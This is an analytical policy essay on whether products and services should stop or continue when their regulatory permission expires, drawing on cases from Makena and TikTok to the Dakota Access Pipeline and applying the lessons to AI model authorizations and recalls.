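The FDA removed one use of the cancer drug Avastin much faster than it removed Makena. In February 2008, it gave Avastin accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer, after a trial in which the drug delayed tumour growth by about five and a half months. Later trials found much shorter delays, no improvement in survival and serious side effects. The FDA proposed ending the approval in December 2010. The maker, Genentech, fought the proposal, and patients testified at a hearing in June 2011 that the drug was keeping them alive. All six advisers voted against keeping the approval, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, ended it on 18 November 2011, 11 months after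 the proposal.

Trial results were available within about two years of approval, so the FDA could base its case on evidence rather than on missing studies. The FDA was also removing less, because Avastin remained on sale for other cancers, doctors could still legally prescribe it for breast cancer, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, continued to cover it. The decision did not force any patient to stop treatment, so it is a better precedent for withdrawing one permitted use of a model than for switching the model off.

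During the covid pandemic, the FDA let companies sell many devices, such as ventilators and remote monitors, without the usual review. It gave some devices individual emergency authorizations and suspended certain requirements for others. In March 2023, it published plans for ending both arrangements.

The suspended requirements returned in stages over 180 days, starting on 11 May 2023, when the public health emergency ended. Companies first had to report injuries and malfunctions, and from August they had to register their devices. When a device needed approval, companies could keep supplying it after 7 November only if the FDA had already accepted their application for review. For devices with individual emergency authorizations, the FDA planned to give 180 days' notice before those authorizations ended.

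Hospitals could keep some of the equipment they had bought. A ventilator, for example, could stay in use if its maker restored it to an approved version or its labelling made clear that it lacked normal approval. The plan combined a wind-down period with a continuation rule for companies that had applied and an exemption for some existing equipment. It is better evidence of how to design an end to temporary authorizations than of how to enforce one, because demand for many of these devices had already fallen.

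### How often conditional approvals end

In a 2024 *JAMA* paper, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed 46 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs for more than five years each. The approvals dated from 2013 to 2017, and each covered one use of a drug.

| Outcome | Approvals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |

Withdrawal is fairly common, at least for cancer drugs. The time from approval to withdrawal also fell over the period, from 9.9 years to 3.6. But confirming trials had shown a benefit in patients' survival or quality of life for only 20 of the 46, so some approvals were converted without a clear answer to the original question. Companies agree to most withdrawals, and a company with other cancer drugs to sell may give up one use more readily than a company with a single product.

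Late trials are a persistent problem. In 2022, the US health department's inspector general found that 35 of the 104 accelerated approvals with unfinished trials had a trial past its original completion date. In April 2024, the FDA's *Ongoing* list for conditions other than cancer and infections, which still included midodrine, contained 19 drugs. Nine had passed the original due date for their final study report. This proportion overstates how often companies are late, because drugs leave the list when the FDA confirms their benefit. Companies may also have agreed later dates for some of the nine drugs, or sent in results that the FDA was still reviewing.

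A law Congress passed in December 2022 lets the FDA require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, when patients are easier to recruit because they can't yet get the drug from a doctor. Companies must report on progress every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is an offence. The law also replaced formal hearings like the one Makena's owners had used with a shorter procedure. The company must still be told the reasons, given a meeting and allowed to appeal in writing, and the public can comment.

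The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Withdrawal took about seven months, from the FDA's proposal in July 2023 to completion in February 2024, compared with 30 months for Makena. But Pepaxto's maker had stopped selling it in the United States in 2021, so few patients had a reason to object. The FDA has not yet had to use the procedure against resistance like that from midodrine's users.

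### Why the products stayed

These cases differ in what would have happened if the authorities had done nothing, and in whether users had something else to turn to.

| Product | If nobody acted | Alternatives for users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midodrine | Sales continued legally | No other drug approved for the condition in 2010 | Stayed on sale |
| Makena | Sales continued legally | No other approved treatment | Removed four years after the failed trial |
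| Saccharin | Sales continued legally | No other calorie-free sweetener in 1977 | Stayed on sale |
| E-cigarettes | Sales continued illegally | A few dozen authorized products, mostly in other flavours | Most spending still on unauthorized products |
| EU devices with old certificates | Sales would have become illegal | Often no device with a new certificate | Lawmakers extended the certificates |
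| Avastin for breast cancer | Approval continued | Other cancer drugs, and Avastin at a doctor's discretion | Approval ended in 11 months |
| Pandemic devices | Relaxed rules ended on a set date | Devices with normal approval | Exit over 180 days |

Missing evidence usually helped the seller. The FDA could not show that midodrine failed to help patients, because the necessary studies did not exist. Utah's prescription pilot and the French camera trial continued for a similar reason. Makena's failed trial gave the FDA a much stronger case, but the company could still dispute the trial's meaning for years.

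Users who feared losing a product were also easier to identify than people who might benefit from its removal. A patient who believes that midodrine prevents fainting can write to the FDA, but someone who would have done better on another treatment doesn't know it. The lack of an approved alternative made patients' appeals more persuasive, although in Makena's case the FDA decided that having no approved treatment was better than having one that didn't work.

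With e-cigarettes and EU devices, the problem was that authorities set dates for thousands of products at once without enough staff or assessors to decide on them in time. Enforcing the deadlines strictly would then have removed good products along with bad ones, and regulators could not easily tell them apart. An expiry date can shift the burden of acting to the company only if someone is available to judge what the company submits.

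### Medicines run out, but software does not

People use up a medicine, so a regulator can end most use within weeks or months by stopping the supply. When the FDA withdrew Makena, some doses had already reached pharmacies and clinics, as Contemporary OB/GYN reported, but those doses could not last for years. A hospital's private copy of an AI model never runs out, so only a recall would end its use.

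A patient whose drug loses approval may still have a few weeks' supply at home, which gives a doctor time to find something else. Customers of a model that runs on a provider's servers have no such reserve, so they need a wind-down period set in law to get the same delay.

Generic drugs are easier to control than copies of an open-weight model because the regulator knows who makes them. The FDA could withdraw approval of Makena and eight generic applications together because each generic relied on Makena's approval.

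## What happened to apps, networks and pipelines that lost their permission?

Apps, phone networks and pipelines work only while somebody runs them, and other businesses build on them. In both respects, they are more like AI than medicines and devices are. In four of the six cases below, operation continued after the permission legally ended. In the other two, driverless cars in California and Russian antivirus software in the United States, it largely stopped.

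Only some of these permissions expired in the strict sense. Uber's London licences and the temporary licences for dealing with Huawei ended on dates fixed in advance. Congress set a date for a ban on TikTok, and a court cancelled the Dakota Access Pipeline's permission.

### TikTok's five reprieves

In April 2024, Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold the American business within 270 days. The ban prohibited app stores from distributing or updating the app and hosting companies from supporting it, but did not apply to users. Companies that violated it faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so a company that served all of them could in theory have owed $850 billion. Only the Attorney General could enforce the law. The Supreme Court upheld it on 17 January 2025, and the ban took effect two days later.

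TikTok then went offline for its American users. Donald Trump, who was about to take office, promised an order delaying the ban, and the service came back within a day. Apple and Google were more cautious and kept the app out of their stores until 13 February, so for almost four weeks existing users could watch videos but nobody new could install the app. The law could therefore stop TikTok, as long as a few large companies feared the penalties.

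Trump removed that fear on 20 January, when his first order told the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days and to assure companies that they had not broken it. Three more orders moved the date to June, September and then December. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14352* (2025) delayed enforcement a fifth time, for 120 days, until 23 January 2026. The order noted that many video creators relied on TikTok for their living and many businesses relied on it for advertising.

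According to the American Action Forum, the law allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced and backed by binding agreements. Executive Functions' *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* (2025) found no report by June 2025 that Trump had certified to Congress that these conditions were met. Even with certification, the extension would have covered only the first 90 days.

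The administration relied instead on the president's discretion over enforcement and his role in national security. American presidents have wide discretion, which they usually justify by limited resources or more urgent priorities. The essay argues that Trump offered neither reason and simply disagreed with the law. Promising companies that they would never be liable went further, because the Supreme Court held in 1838 that a president has no power to license illegal conduct. This is a strong argument, but no court had ruled on it. Nobody had sued the government by then, partly because it was unclear who had suffered the direct harm that American courts require.

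TikTok's American business moved to a joint venture on 22 January 2026, one day before the last delay ended. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and Abu Dhabi's MGX together own 45%, and ByteDance keeps nearly 20%, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). The venture licenses TikTok's recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data.

That licence is the weakest part of the deal, because the law forbids cooperation with ByteDance on operating the algorithm. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours a hard line on China, argued that the licence exposes the venture to significant legal liability. Trump had already determined that the deal complied with the law, which leaves that decision to the president. In July, the Justice Department (2026) concluded that the venture functions independently of ByteDance, so officials could use its version of TikTok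 on government devices. By August, the administration had lifted the ban on TikTok on federal devices (Sunil, 2026).

The threat of a ban probably led to the sale, a year late. It is harder to judge whether the sale removed the influence that worried Congress. Senator Markey (2026) complained in a May letter to the venture that it had disclosed little about its safeguards.

### Uber's London licences

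Uber received its first London licence, for five years, in May 2012. Transport for London (TfL), which regulates taxis and minicabs, extended it briefly, then refused to renew it in September 2017 because of failures in how the company reported crimes and checked drivers. The licence expired on 30 September, according to the *First Witness Statement of Thomas Elvidge* (2018), which Uber submitted for its appeal.

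Uber's cars kept running because London's rules let an operator continue until a court decides its appeal. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates' Court* (2019) records that by the hearing in June 2018, Transport for London had stopped opposing a licence, though it still tested Uber's evidence. The chief magistrate granted Uber a 15-month licence with conditions.

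TfL refused Uber a licence for a second time on 25 November 2019. In *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019), TfL acknowledged that Uber had improved its leadership, culture and systems but identified "a pattern of failures". CiTTi Magazine reported that unauthorised drivers had put their own photos on other drivers' accounts and picked up passengers on at least 14,000 uninsured trips. Uber again appealed and kept operating. In September 2020, Westminster Magistrates' Court found the company fit to hold a licence despite its past failings and granted it one for 18 months (TransportXtra's *Judge overturns Uber’s London ban* (2020)). TfL itself granted the next licence, for 30 months, in 2022.

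Uber operated for about 19 months while its two appeals were pending, longer than either of the licences it won from the courts. In *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, Gerald Gouriet and Charles Holland, barristers who had acted for London's taxi drivers, object to the second ruling, pointing out that Uber committed many safety breaches while it was effectively on probation. The judge gave more weight to what the company had fixed since.

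The short licences worked fairly well, judging by what Uber changed. The company had to reapply to TfL every year or two and show that it had improved, and TfL accepted that it had. But a firm that can correct its faults during an appeal has little to fear from a refusal, because the court judges the company as it is on the day of the hearing.

### Growing too big to ban

Uber is a leading example in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, a paper by two American law professors (Pollman and Barry, 2017). The paper defines the term as pursuing a business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Its other examples include Airbnb, Tesla and the fantasy sports site DraftKings.

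Such companies start in a legal grey area, or break the law outright, and ask forgiveness later. They use investors' money to grow quickly, so that by the time a regulator acts, a ban would take a service away from many people. Then they ask those people for political help, which is easy because the company can reach every user at once through its app. Uber counted 3.5 million users and 40,000 drivers in London, and its petition after TfL's first refusal gathered more than 850,000 signatures.

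Growth matters so much because a ban would disrupt more people with every new user, while the legal case against the company stays the same. DraftKings and its rival FanDuel paid millions to settle investigations and still mobilised their users to help pass laws that allowed their business, according to Pollman and Barry's summary for Oxford Law Blogs (2017). The strategy suits companies with plenty of money and a product that expands easily, which describes most large AI providers.

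The theory describes a deliberate plan, so it explains some of these cases better than others. TikTok became popular years before Congress passed its law, and American carriers bought Huawei equipment only for its low price. Both were still hard to remove because users and carriers had come to depend on them.

### Huawei equipment in rural networks

In May 2019, the US Commerce Department restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. Many small rural carriers had bought Huawei's equipment because it was cheap, and they needed its software updates and parts to keep their networks running. The department therefore issued a temporary 90-day licence, which it extended five times before letting it expire on 13 August 2020. The networks stayed on after that because the licence covered dealings with Huawei, not the use of equipment carriers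 already owned.

Congress had meanwhile decided to pay carriers to remove equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. It provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to $4.98 billion, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could at first cover only about 39.5% of them. Industrial Cyber's *FCC’s Reimbursement Program shows progress in removing national security risks* explains that each carrier had to finish within a year of its first payment. To meet that deadline, a carrier would have had to pay the other 60% itself or leave some customers without service.

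In December 2024, Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. For the smaller carriers, new payments in May 2025 started another one-year period, which ended on 8 May 2026. By mid-June, carriers had certified the removal as complete in 53 of 126 projects, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Most of the others received extensions. In their latest updates, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15% a shortage of workers, 15% bad weather and 11% delays with permits or access to sites.

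Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) notes that only 13 projects were finished as of December 2025. Carriers may have saved their paperwork for the deadline, which would exaggerate the jump. Still, most carriers could not afford the work required by the earlier deadlines, and progress sped up greatly once they had the full amount.

The FCC had ways to enforce the date. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem must repay all the money and can lose access to other federal subsidies. In March, the commission refused two requests for extensions because the carriers had not shown why the delay was beyond their control. But it can hardly punish a company because its radio equipment arrived late, and switching off a rural network would cut off people who may have no other signal. Carriers with extensions were still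 filing progress reports in the autumn.

### Oil without an easement

The Dakota Access Pipeline carries oil from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation, and the tribe fears that a leak would poison its drinking water. The federal government owns the land there, so the pipeline needs an easement (a right to cross someone else's land) from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps granted one in 2017 without a full environmental review, and oil began to flow that year.

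On 6 July 2020, a federal judge in Washington cancelled the easement and gave the company 30 days to empty the pipeline. The company argued that it would lose up to $643 million in the rest of 2020 and $1.4 billion in 2021, and that oil producers would have to shut at least 3,460 wells because trains could not carry the extra oil. The tribes replied that the pandemic had already closed more wells than that. The U.S. District Court (2020) accepted that a shutdown would do real harm but found it more dangerous to let companies "build first and consider environmental consequences later". If heavy investment could save a project from cancellation, every developer would try to grow too big to ban by investing as much as possible before the courts could rule.

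Appeal judges suspended the order on 5 August, the day the pipeline was supposed to be empty, and the shutdown never happened. The following January, the D.C. Circuit (2021) agreed that the easement was void but reversed the order to stop the oil. It held that the judge could not shut the pipeline without applying the separate legal test for an injunction, which weighs the harm on each side. The court also distinguished an easement from a permit to operate. Cancelling a building permit naturally ends the building work, but a pipeline without an easement trespasses on federal land whether or not it contains oil.

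That left the Corps, as the landowner's agent, to decide what to do, and the court expected it to "decide promptly". The Corps let the oil flow while it carried out the review. When the tribe sued again in 2024, a judge ruled that this choice was within the Corps' discretion, according to News From The States.

The Corps had predicted that the review would take about 13 months. It took almost five and a half years. In 2020, the judge had warned that the Corps and the company would have little incentive to finish on time if the easement stayed in force. In the event, they lost the easement but kept the oil, and the incentive was just as weak. (Federal reviews of this kind are often slow, however. The average at the time was 3.6 years.)

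The Corps approved a new easement in May 2026, after the pipeline had run without one for nearly six years. KFGO's *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe files lawsuit to shut down Dakota Access Pipeline* (2026) reports that the tribe filed another lawsuit on 9 October to overturn the approval and stop the oil. The pipeline still carries 500,000 to 525,000 barrels a day.

An AI system whose EU certificate has expired could end up in the same position, because someone would have to decide whether existing users must stop using it, and the easiest decision is to wait.

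### Two withdrawals that held

On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, with immediate effect. On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The department suspended the permits partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise could still test cars with a person at the wheel.

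Two days later, Cruise paused its driverless service in the rest of the country. It never brought back its driverless taxis in California, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise had been trying to grow fast. In August 2023, the state had allowed it to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour, but after several crashes Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night. Few people could have come to depend on so small a fleet within two months. Passengers could still take a taxi, an Uber or a driverless car from Waymo, which kept its permits. City officials had opposed the expansion from the start, and few people defended Cruise after the accident.

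On 20 June 2024, the Commerce Department announced that Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, could make no new sales in the United States from 20 July but could keep updating existing users' software until 29 September. People who already had the software could legally keep it. The department feared that the Russian government could use the software to spy on Americans or install malicious code.

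Kaspersky's withdrawal from the American market had a wind-down period of about 100 days and ended most existing use without a recall. Antivirus software needs constant updates to recognise new threats, so an old copy soon becomes almost useless. Kaspersky closed its American business and arranged to move its customers, about a million people, to an American product called UltraAV. Some complained that UltraAV had been installed on their computers without their permission. Federal agencies had already removed Kaspersky's software after a 2017 order, so the government was not depending on a product it wanted to ban.

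Stopping updates would do much less to stop a hospital from using its private copy of an AI model, because the hospital could use it to read scans for years before the results became noticeably outdated.

### What differed

The number of users only partly explains which services stayed past their deadlines. TikTok had by far the most users, but the pipeline serves a fairly small group of oil companies, and many of the Huawei networks are in thinly populated areas. Kaspersky left on schedule even though it had about a million American customers.

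A single point of control makes it easier to shut a system down, but officials must also be willing to use it. A handful of companies could have kept TikTok offline, and one operator could have stopped the oil, but the officials who could have insisted on it chose not to. The Huawei programme had strong political support, but workers had to visit thousands of sites. A popular model on its provider's servers would resemble TikTok in having few points of control, while private copies in hundreds of hospitals would be spread out more like Huawei's equipment.

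The results match the availability of substitutes more closely. Customers of Cruise and Kaspersky could switch within days at little cost. Replacing a rural phone network takes years, and North Dakota's oil producers had no other pipeline with enough room. Substitutes also affect political support, since an official risks less by stopping a service that people can easily replace.

London is the exception. Uber's passengers could have used taxis or minicabs, and the regulator twice wanted the company to stop operating. Uber kept running because the rule on appeals delayed any stop until a court had ruled, whereas Cruise's suspension applied from the first day. Whether the law lets a company keep operating during a dispute can therefore matter as much as any of the four factors in the table.

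| Case | Users | Ready substitutes | Single point of control | Political support for stopping | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | About 170 million | Other video apps, but creators would lose their followers | Yes, app stores and hosts | Congress in favour, president against | Continued for a year, then changed owners |
| Uber in London | 3.5 million, by its own count | Taxis and minicabs | Yes, one licensed company | Mixed; TfL dropped its opposition in 2018 | Continued on short licences |
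| Huawei equipment | Customers of mostly small carriers | Available, but slow and expensive to install | No, 126 separate projects | Strong, but short of money until 2024 | Removal unfinished |
| Dakota Access | Oil producers and refiners | Not enough trains | Yes, one pipeline | Weak; the Corps and North Dakota wanted it open | Continued, with a new easement in 2026 |
| Cruise | Passengers of at most 150 cars at a time in San Francisco | Waymo, taxis and Uber | Yes, one fleet | Strong after the accident | Stopped |
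| Kaspersky | About 1 million US customers | Many antivirus programs | Partly; sales and updates, but not installed copies | Strong, with little opposition | Sales and updates stopped |

These six cases suggest causes but do not prove them. They are well-known disputes chosen partly for how they ended. In the two that stopped, several factors made stopping easier, including good substitutes and weak political resistance, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

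## Should an expired permission mean a stop or continued operation?

Lawmakers writing rules for AI have to choose whether a system whose authorization expires must stop immediately, may continue until the authority decides on renewal, must wind down on a fixed schedule, or may keep existing users but admit no new ones. Outside AI, Makena's approval ended on the day of the FDA's decision, while Uber's passengers in London noticed no change when its licence ran out.

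### Four answers and the objections to them

People who favour an immediate stop can point out that everyone knew the expiry date in advance. A hospital that buys a system certified for four years can plan for the certificate to end, and a company that wants to continue can apply early. Another argument is that patients gain nothing from a few more months of a product with no proven benefit, which was FDA staff's reason for refusing to wind Makena down slowly.

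If the authority is late in deciding on a renewal, a stop can cut users off from a system that may be safe. Short temporary permissions could cover the delay, but only if the authority has enough staff to issue them.

Under American law, a federal licence holder who applies for renewal on time can continue operating until the agency decides. This is fair to the holder, who has done everything the law requires and shouldn't lose a business because an official has a backlog. But at the Indian Point nuclear plant, the rule left the commission with no deadline for deciding. The authority could still order a recall if an AI system proved dangerous, though that would put the burden of acting back on the authority, which the end date was meant to avoid.

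Covis asked for a wind-down period for Makena, and Kaspersky's customers had one. Much of the difficulty of leaving comes from having to do it quickly. An insurer with six months can test a new model on old claims, but with only a weekend it has to find people to do the work by hand. Opponents can object that users are still harmed during the wind-down, and that the company will try to bargain over its end date too. The risk of bargaining is smaller if the provider can't sign up new customers, because fewer people are left to protest as existing customers leave.

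When a certificate expires under the AI Act, the most likely result is also that existing customers keep the system and new ones can't buy it. This avoids disrupting customers who already rely on the system. But use can still grow, because a hospital network with one account can extend the system from one ward to twenty. The arrangement also treats customers arbitrarily. A hospital that bought a tool in May keeps it, while its neighbour can't buy it in June, although the evidence about the tool is the same. Defenders can answer that the number of existing customers will fall anyway, because providers retire most hosted models within a year or two. However, private copies can run for much longer.

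A law can combine a wind-down with a ban on new users, so that the problem doesn't grow during the wind-down and the ban doesn't last indefinitely.

### A test for whether stopping is worthwhile

Stopping is worthwhile if the net harm it prevents per user is greater than the burden of switching per user. Net harm is the harm the system does minus its benefits, compared with whatever people would use instead. If the alternative is worse, net harm is negative and stopping isn't worthwhile.

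Suppose a financial advice service costs each user a net $4 a month through bad decisions, and each user would keep using it for another 12 months unless it was stopped. (These figures and those below are invented.) Stopping it prevents $48 of harm per user. In month 6, a user has little data to move and can switch for $20. By month 24, that user has years of records in the service and has connected it to a bank and a tax program, so switching costs $90.

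| Decision | Harm prevented per user | Switching cost per user | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once in month 6 | $48 | $20 | $28 gain |
| Stop at once in month 24 | $48 | $90 | $42 loss |
| Three-month wind-down from month 24 | $36 | $30 | $6 gain |

The three-month wind-down allows $12 of harm that an immediate stop would prevent, but users who have time to move their records save $60. Another month would add $4 of harm, so it is worthwhile only if it cuts the switching cost by more than $4.

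The table leaves out the number of users because it multiplies the harm and the switching cost equally, so it doesn't change the answer. Uber's London petition was therefore poor evidence of how much each user would lose, though it was good evidence of how many people would complain. A popular service is harder to stop the more each user depends on it and the more political pressure its users can apply together.

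The number of users does matter if the cost per user depends on how many leave at once. If 500 hospitals need a new supplier in the same month, engineers become scarce and expensive, much as the carriers replacing Huawei's equipment ran short of parts and workers. The harm per user can also rise with the number of users. If all banks rely on the same faulty model, they may make the same mistake on the same day.

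New users have nothing to move to another service, so turning them away causes almost no disruption, and any net harm from serving them is a reason to refuse. It can therefore be right to close a service to new users even when stopping it for everyone would be wrong.

The test's weak point is the $4 estimate of harm. An immediate stop in month 24 would be worthwhile if the harm were more than $7.50 a month, or if people would otherwise have used the service for another 23 months. An authority seldom knows either figure precisely enough to tell. Utah's officials, for example, still had little evidence when their prescription pilot's first term ended. A company can usually document its customers' switching costs much more easily than a regulator can measure the harm, so arguing about the test on the expiry date will tend to favour the company.

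### How providers gain from dependence

An authority that applies this test on the expiry date also shows every provider how to avoid a stop. In the example, an immediate stop is worthwhile only if the cost of switching is below $48, so a provider that raises it from $20 to $50 before that date can keep its users. If the provider earns $10 a month from each user, the extra year is worth $120 per user, and it would gain by spending almost that amount to raise the switching cost.

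A provider can do this without appearing to act in bad faith, since a memory of past conversations, connections to other software and cheap three-year contracts all please customers while making it harder for them to leave. The authority faces what economists call a commitment problem. It would do better if it could bind itself in advance to stop the service, but when the permission expires, stopping no longer seems worthwhile, and the provider can see that from the start.

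Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, put this into a formal model. A regulator approves an activity before anyone knows its effect on society. The effect then becomes known, and the regulator can order the firm to undo the activity at a cost *k*. If the activity does harm *h* in each period, and the future counts *n* times as much as the present, the regulator orders a reversal only if

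*n* × *h* > *k*.

This is the stopping test in different symbols. Activities that do less harm than this threshold continue, although the regulator would have blocked them at the start if it had known how harmful they were. When the firm can choose *k*, it makes the activity more expensive to reverse than is best for society. Ottaviani and Wickelgren's example is Facebook, which bought WhatsApp with regulators' approval and then began to integrate the two platforms, making a later break-up more expensive.

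The firm in the model itself pays for the reversal, so it has some reason to keep *k* down. When an AI permission expires, customers pay most of the switching cost, so the provider has less reason for restraint and the problem is probably worse than the paper implies.

The model also gives a good reason for regulators not to reverse too readily. A firm that fears it will have to undo its investment may never make it, even if the activity would probably have benefited society. The ideal remedy is to compensate the firm. Failing that, the regulator can promise to tolerate mild harm, but outsiders would struggle to check whether it kept that promise. A fixed end date is easier to check. The firm also knows how long it has to recover its investment, so a strict date should deter fewer useful projects than the threat of a reversal at any time.

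### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A regulator that promises to be strict may discourage companies from testing their products. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models this problem in two stages. Before launch, the company pays for tests and everyone sees the results. After launch, ordinary use keeps producing information at no direct cost until someone withdraws the product permanently.

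The regulator constantly updates its estimate of the probability that the product is good. The best policy for society has three thresholds for this probability. The company should abandon testing if the probability falls below the lowest threshold and launch the product if it reaches the highest. A product already on sale should be taken off the market if the probability falls to the middle threshold.

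Evidence too weak for a first approval can be strong enough to keep a product on sale, because withdrawal is final while continued use produces more information. If the launch threshold were 80% and the withdrawal threshold 40%, a product at 60% would not get a first approval but should stay on sale if it already had one. This reasoning supports renewing permissions on easier terms than granting them, even if switching costs nothing.

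Left alone, the company in the model would launch at once and never withdraw, because it earns the same whether the product is good or bad. The regulator can control approval and withdrawal, and it can impose liability, which makes the company pay for as long as a bad product is on sale. The right mix depends on how much a good product benefits society beyond the company's own profit:

- If that extra benefit is small, the regulator should keep the ideal thresholds for approval and withdrawal, and use liability to stop the company spending too long testing poor prospects.
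- If it is large, as with a vaccine, liability would discourage valuable testing. The regulator should drop it, approve on less evidence and wait for worse news before ordering a withdrawal.

This second result supports a narrower kind of leniency than a provider might claim when its permission expires. In the model, the regulator announces its thresholds at the outset and keeps to them, and its leniency encourages testing before launch. A regulator that gives way at expiry because users have come to depend on a system encourages dependence instead. The model also treats withdrawal as costless, so it offers no guidance on how to weigh users' switching costs.

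*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) considers a regulator that can act only once a product is on the market. It can investigate, impose a fine for harm it can prove, or ban the product. It can also try to ban a product without proof of harm, but political and judicial obstacles sometimes block the attempt. If the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, a company that investigates its own product risks a fine and gains nothing, so it doesn't investigate. To make companies look for harm, the regulator may need the power to ban without proof even when it expects the harm to be small.

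An expiry date has a similar effect if operation stops by default, because the company loses its market unless it produces evidence. Letting the system continue until the authority decides weakens that incentive. But the model deals mainly with products that a company can't easily change, and providers can often repair an AI system, as Anthropic did with its new filter for Fable 5. When a repair is possible, a conditional renewal may be better than either a ban or unrestricted use.

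### How fast to adopt something that may be hard to undo

Economists disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI while its harms are unknown, but in two of the main models, the answer depends on whether people can stop using it.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can adopt a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it can't go back. The paper's example is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning. In the model, people learn about the danger over time regardless of how many sectors use the technology, so it is best to start where the possible damage is smallest and speed up only after a long period without disaster. Faster improvement can call for slower adoption, because the possible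 damage grows with the technology's abilities.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that people discover harms only by using AI. Waiting then teaches them nothing. Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, the possible damage is 3 in each, and the second period counts 90% as much as the first. Ignoring what people would learn, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of damage is below 33%. If they can learn and then stop, the limit rises to 49%. If they can't stop, it falls to 21%. (The 49% follows from the paper's equation for expected benefits. The general formula printed in the January 2024 manuscript has a sign error and would give a much higher limit.)

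Gans's assumption suits Utah's pilot better, since the state wanted data on how the AI performs with real patients. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption suits dangers that researchers can find in a laboratory, such as a model's ability to hack. On either assumption, an expiry date that the authority will enforce makes it reasonable to approve systems that would otherwise be too risky. If everyone expects the authority not to enforce the date, it should approve fewer systems.

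### What legal scholars found about laws with end dates

Legislators have used end dates for much longer than AI regulators have. Gersen (2007) argued in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law is easier to pass than a permanent one but harder to keep, because opponents resist it less if it will lapse, and supporters have to win again to renew it. He thought temporary laws particularly suitable for new risks, because legislators can decide again with better information.

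American states have tried a version of this on their own agencies since Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law in 1976. These laws close an agency on a set date unless the legislature renews it after a review. Legislatures renewed most of the agencies, often with changes, and most of those they closed were minor. Counting only closures therefore understates what the reviews achieved, just as counting only lapsed licences would for Uber's short licences in London.

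In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation*, Ranchordás (2014) distinguishes a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date, from an experimental law, which tries out a rule for a limited time and requires an evaluation. The French camera trial was an experiment in this sense, but its evaluation was inconclusive. An end date guarantees another decision, even if there is no better evidence to base it on.

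An authority that lets an AI permission expire may upset the permission's supporters, as legislators may when they let a law lapse, but it may also disable a tool that a hospital is using that day. It will therefore probably face more pressure to renew than the history of sunset laws suggests.

### The 2026 debate over blocking models

American politicians and AI companies spent much of 2026 arguing about who may block a model and by what procedure. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, it called for a statutory process and said a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model already on the market. In effect, it wanted a model to stay in use until the authority had justified recalling it.

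The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has also called for legislation, partly because the government gave the affected company no due process. It was writing about the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a safety bill negotiated by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlining a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei rejected a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), the speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the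 next one, and the government might also be able to block training or releases.

If the authority does nothing, a company has to stop when its permission expires but may go ahead when a waiting period ends. The wait gives regulators time to examine a model, but they would need a separate power to act on what they found. Blocking a release has one large advantage over a later recall, which is that the model has no customers yet, so nobody has to pay to switch.

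David Sacks, the White House adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggested that the companies may want regulation to protect their market position and block new competitors. Amodei had acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation attracted this accusation.

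Other critics think the industry is offering too little. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether AI companies should police themselves at all, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic's first version of the waiting period lasts only 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when the only safe course is to stop.

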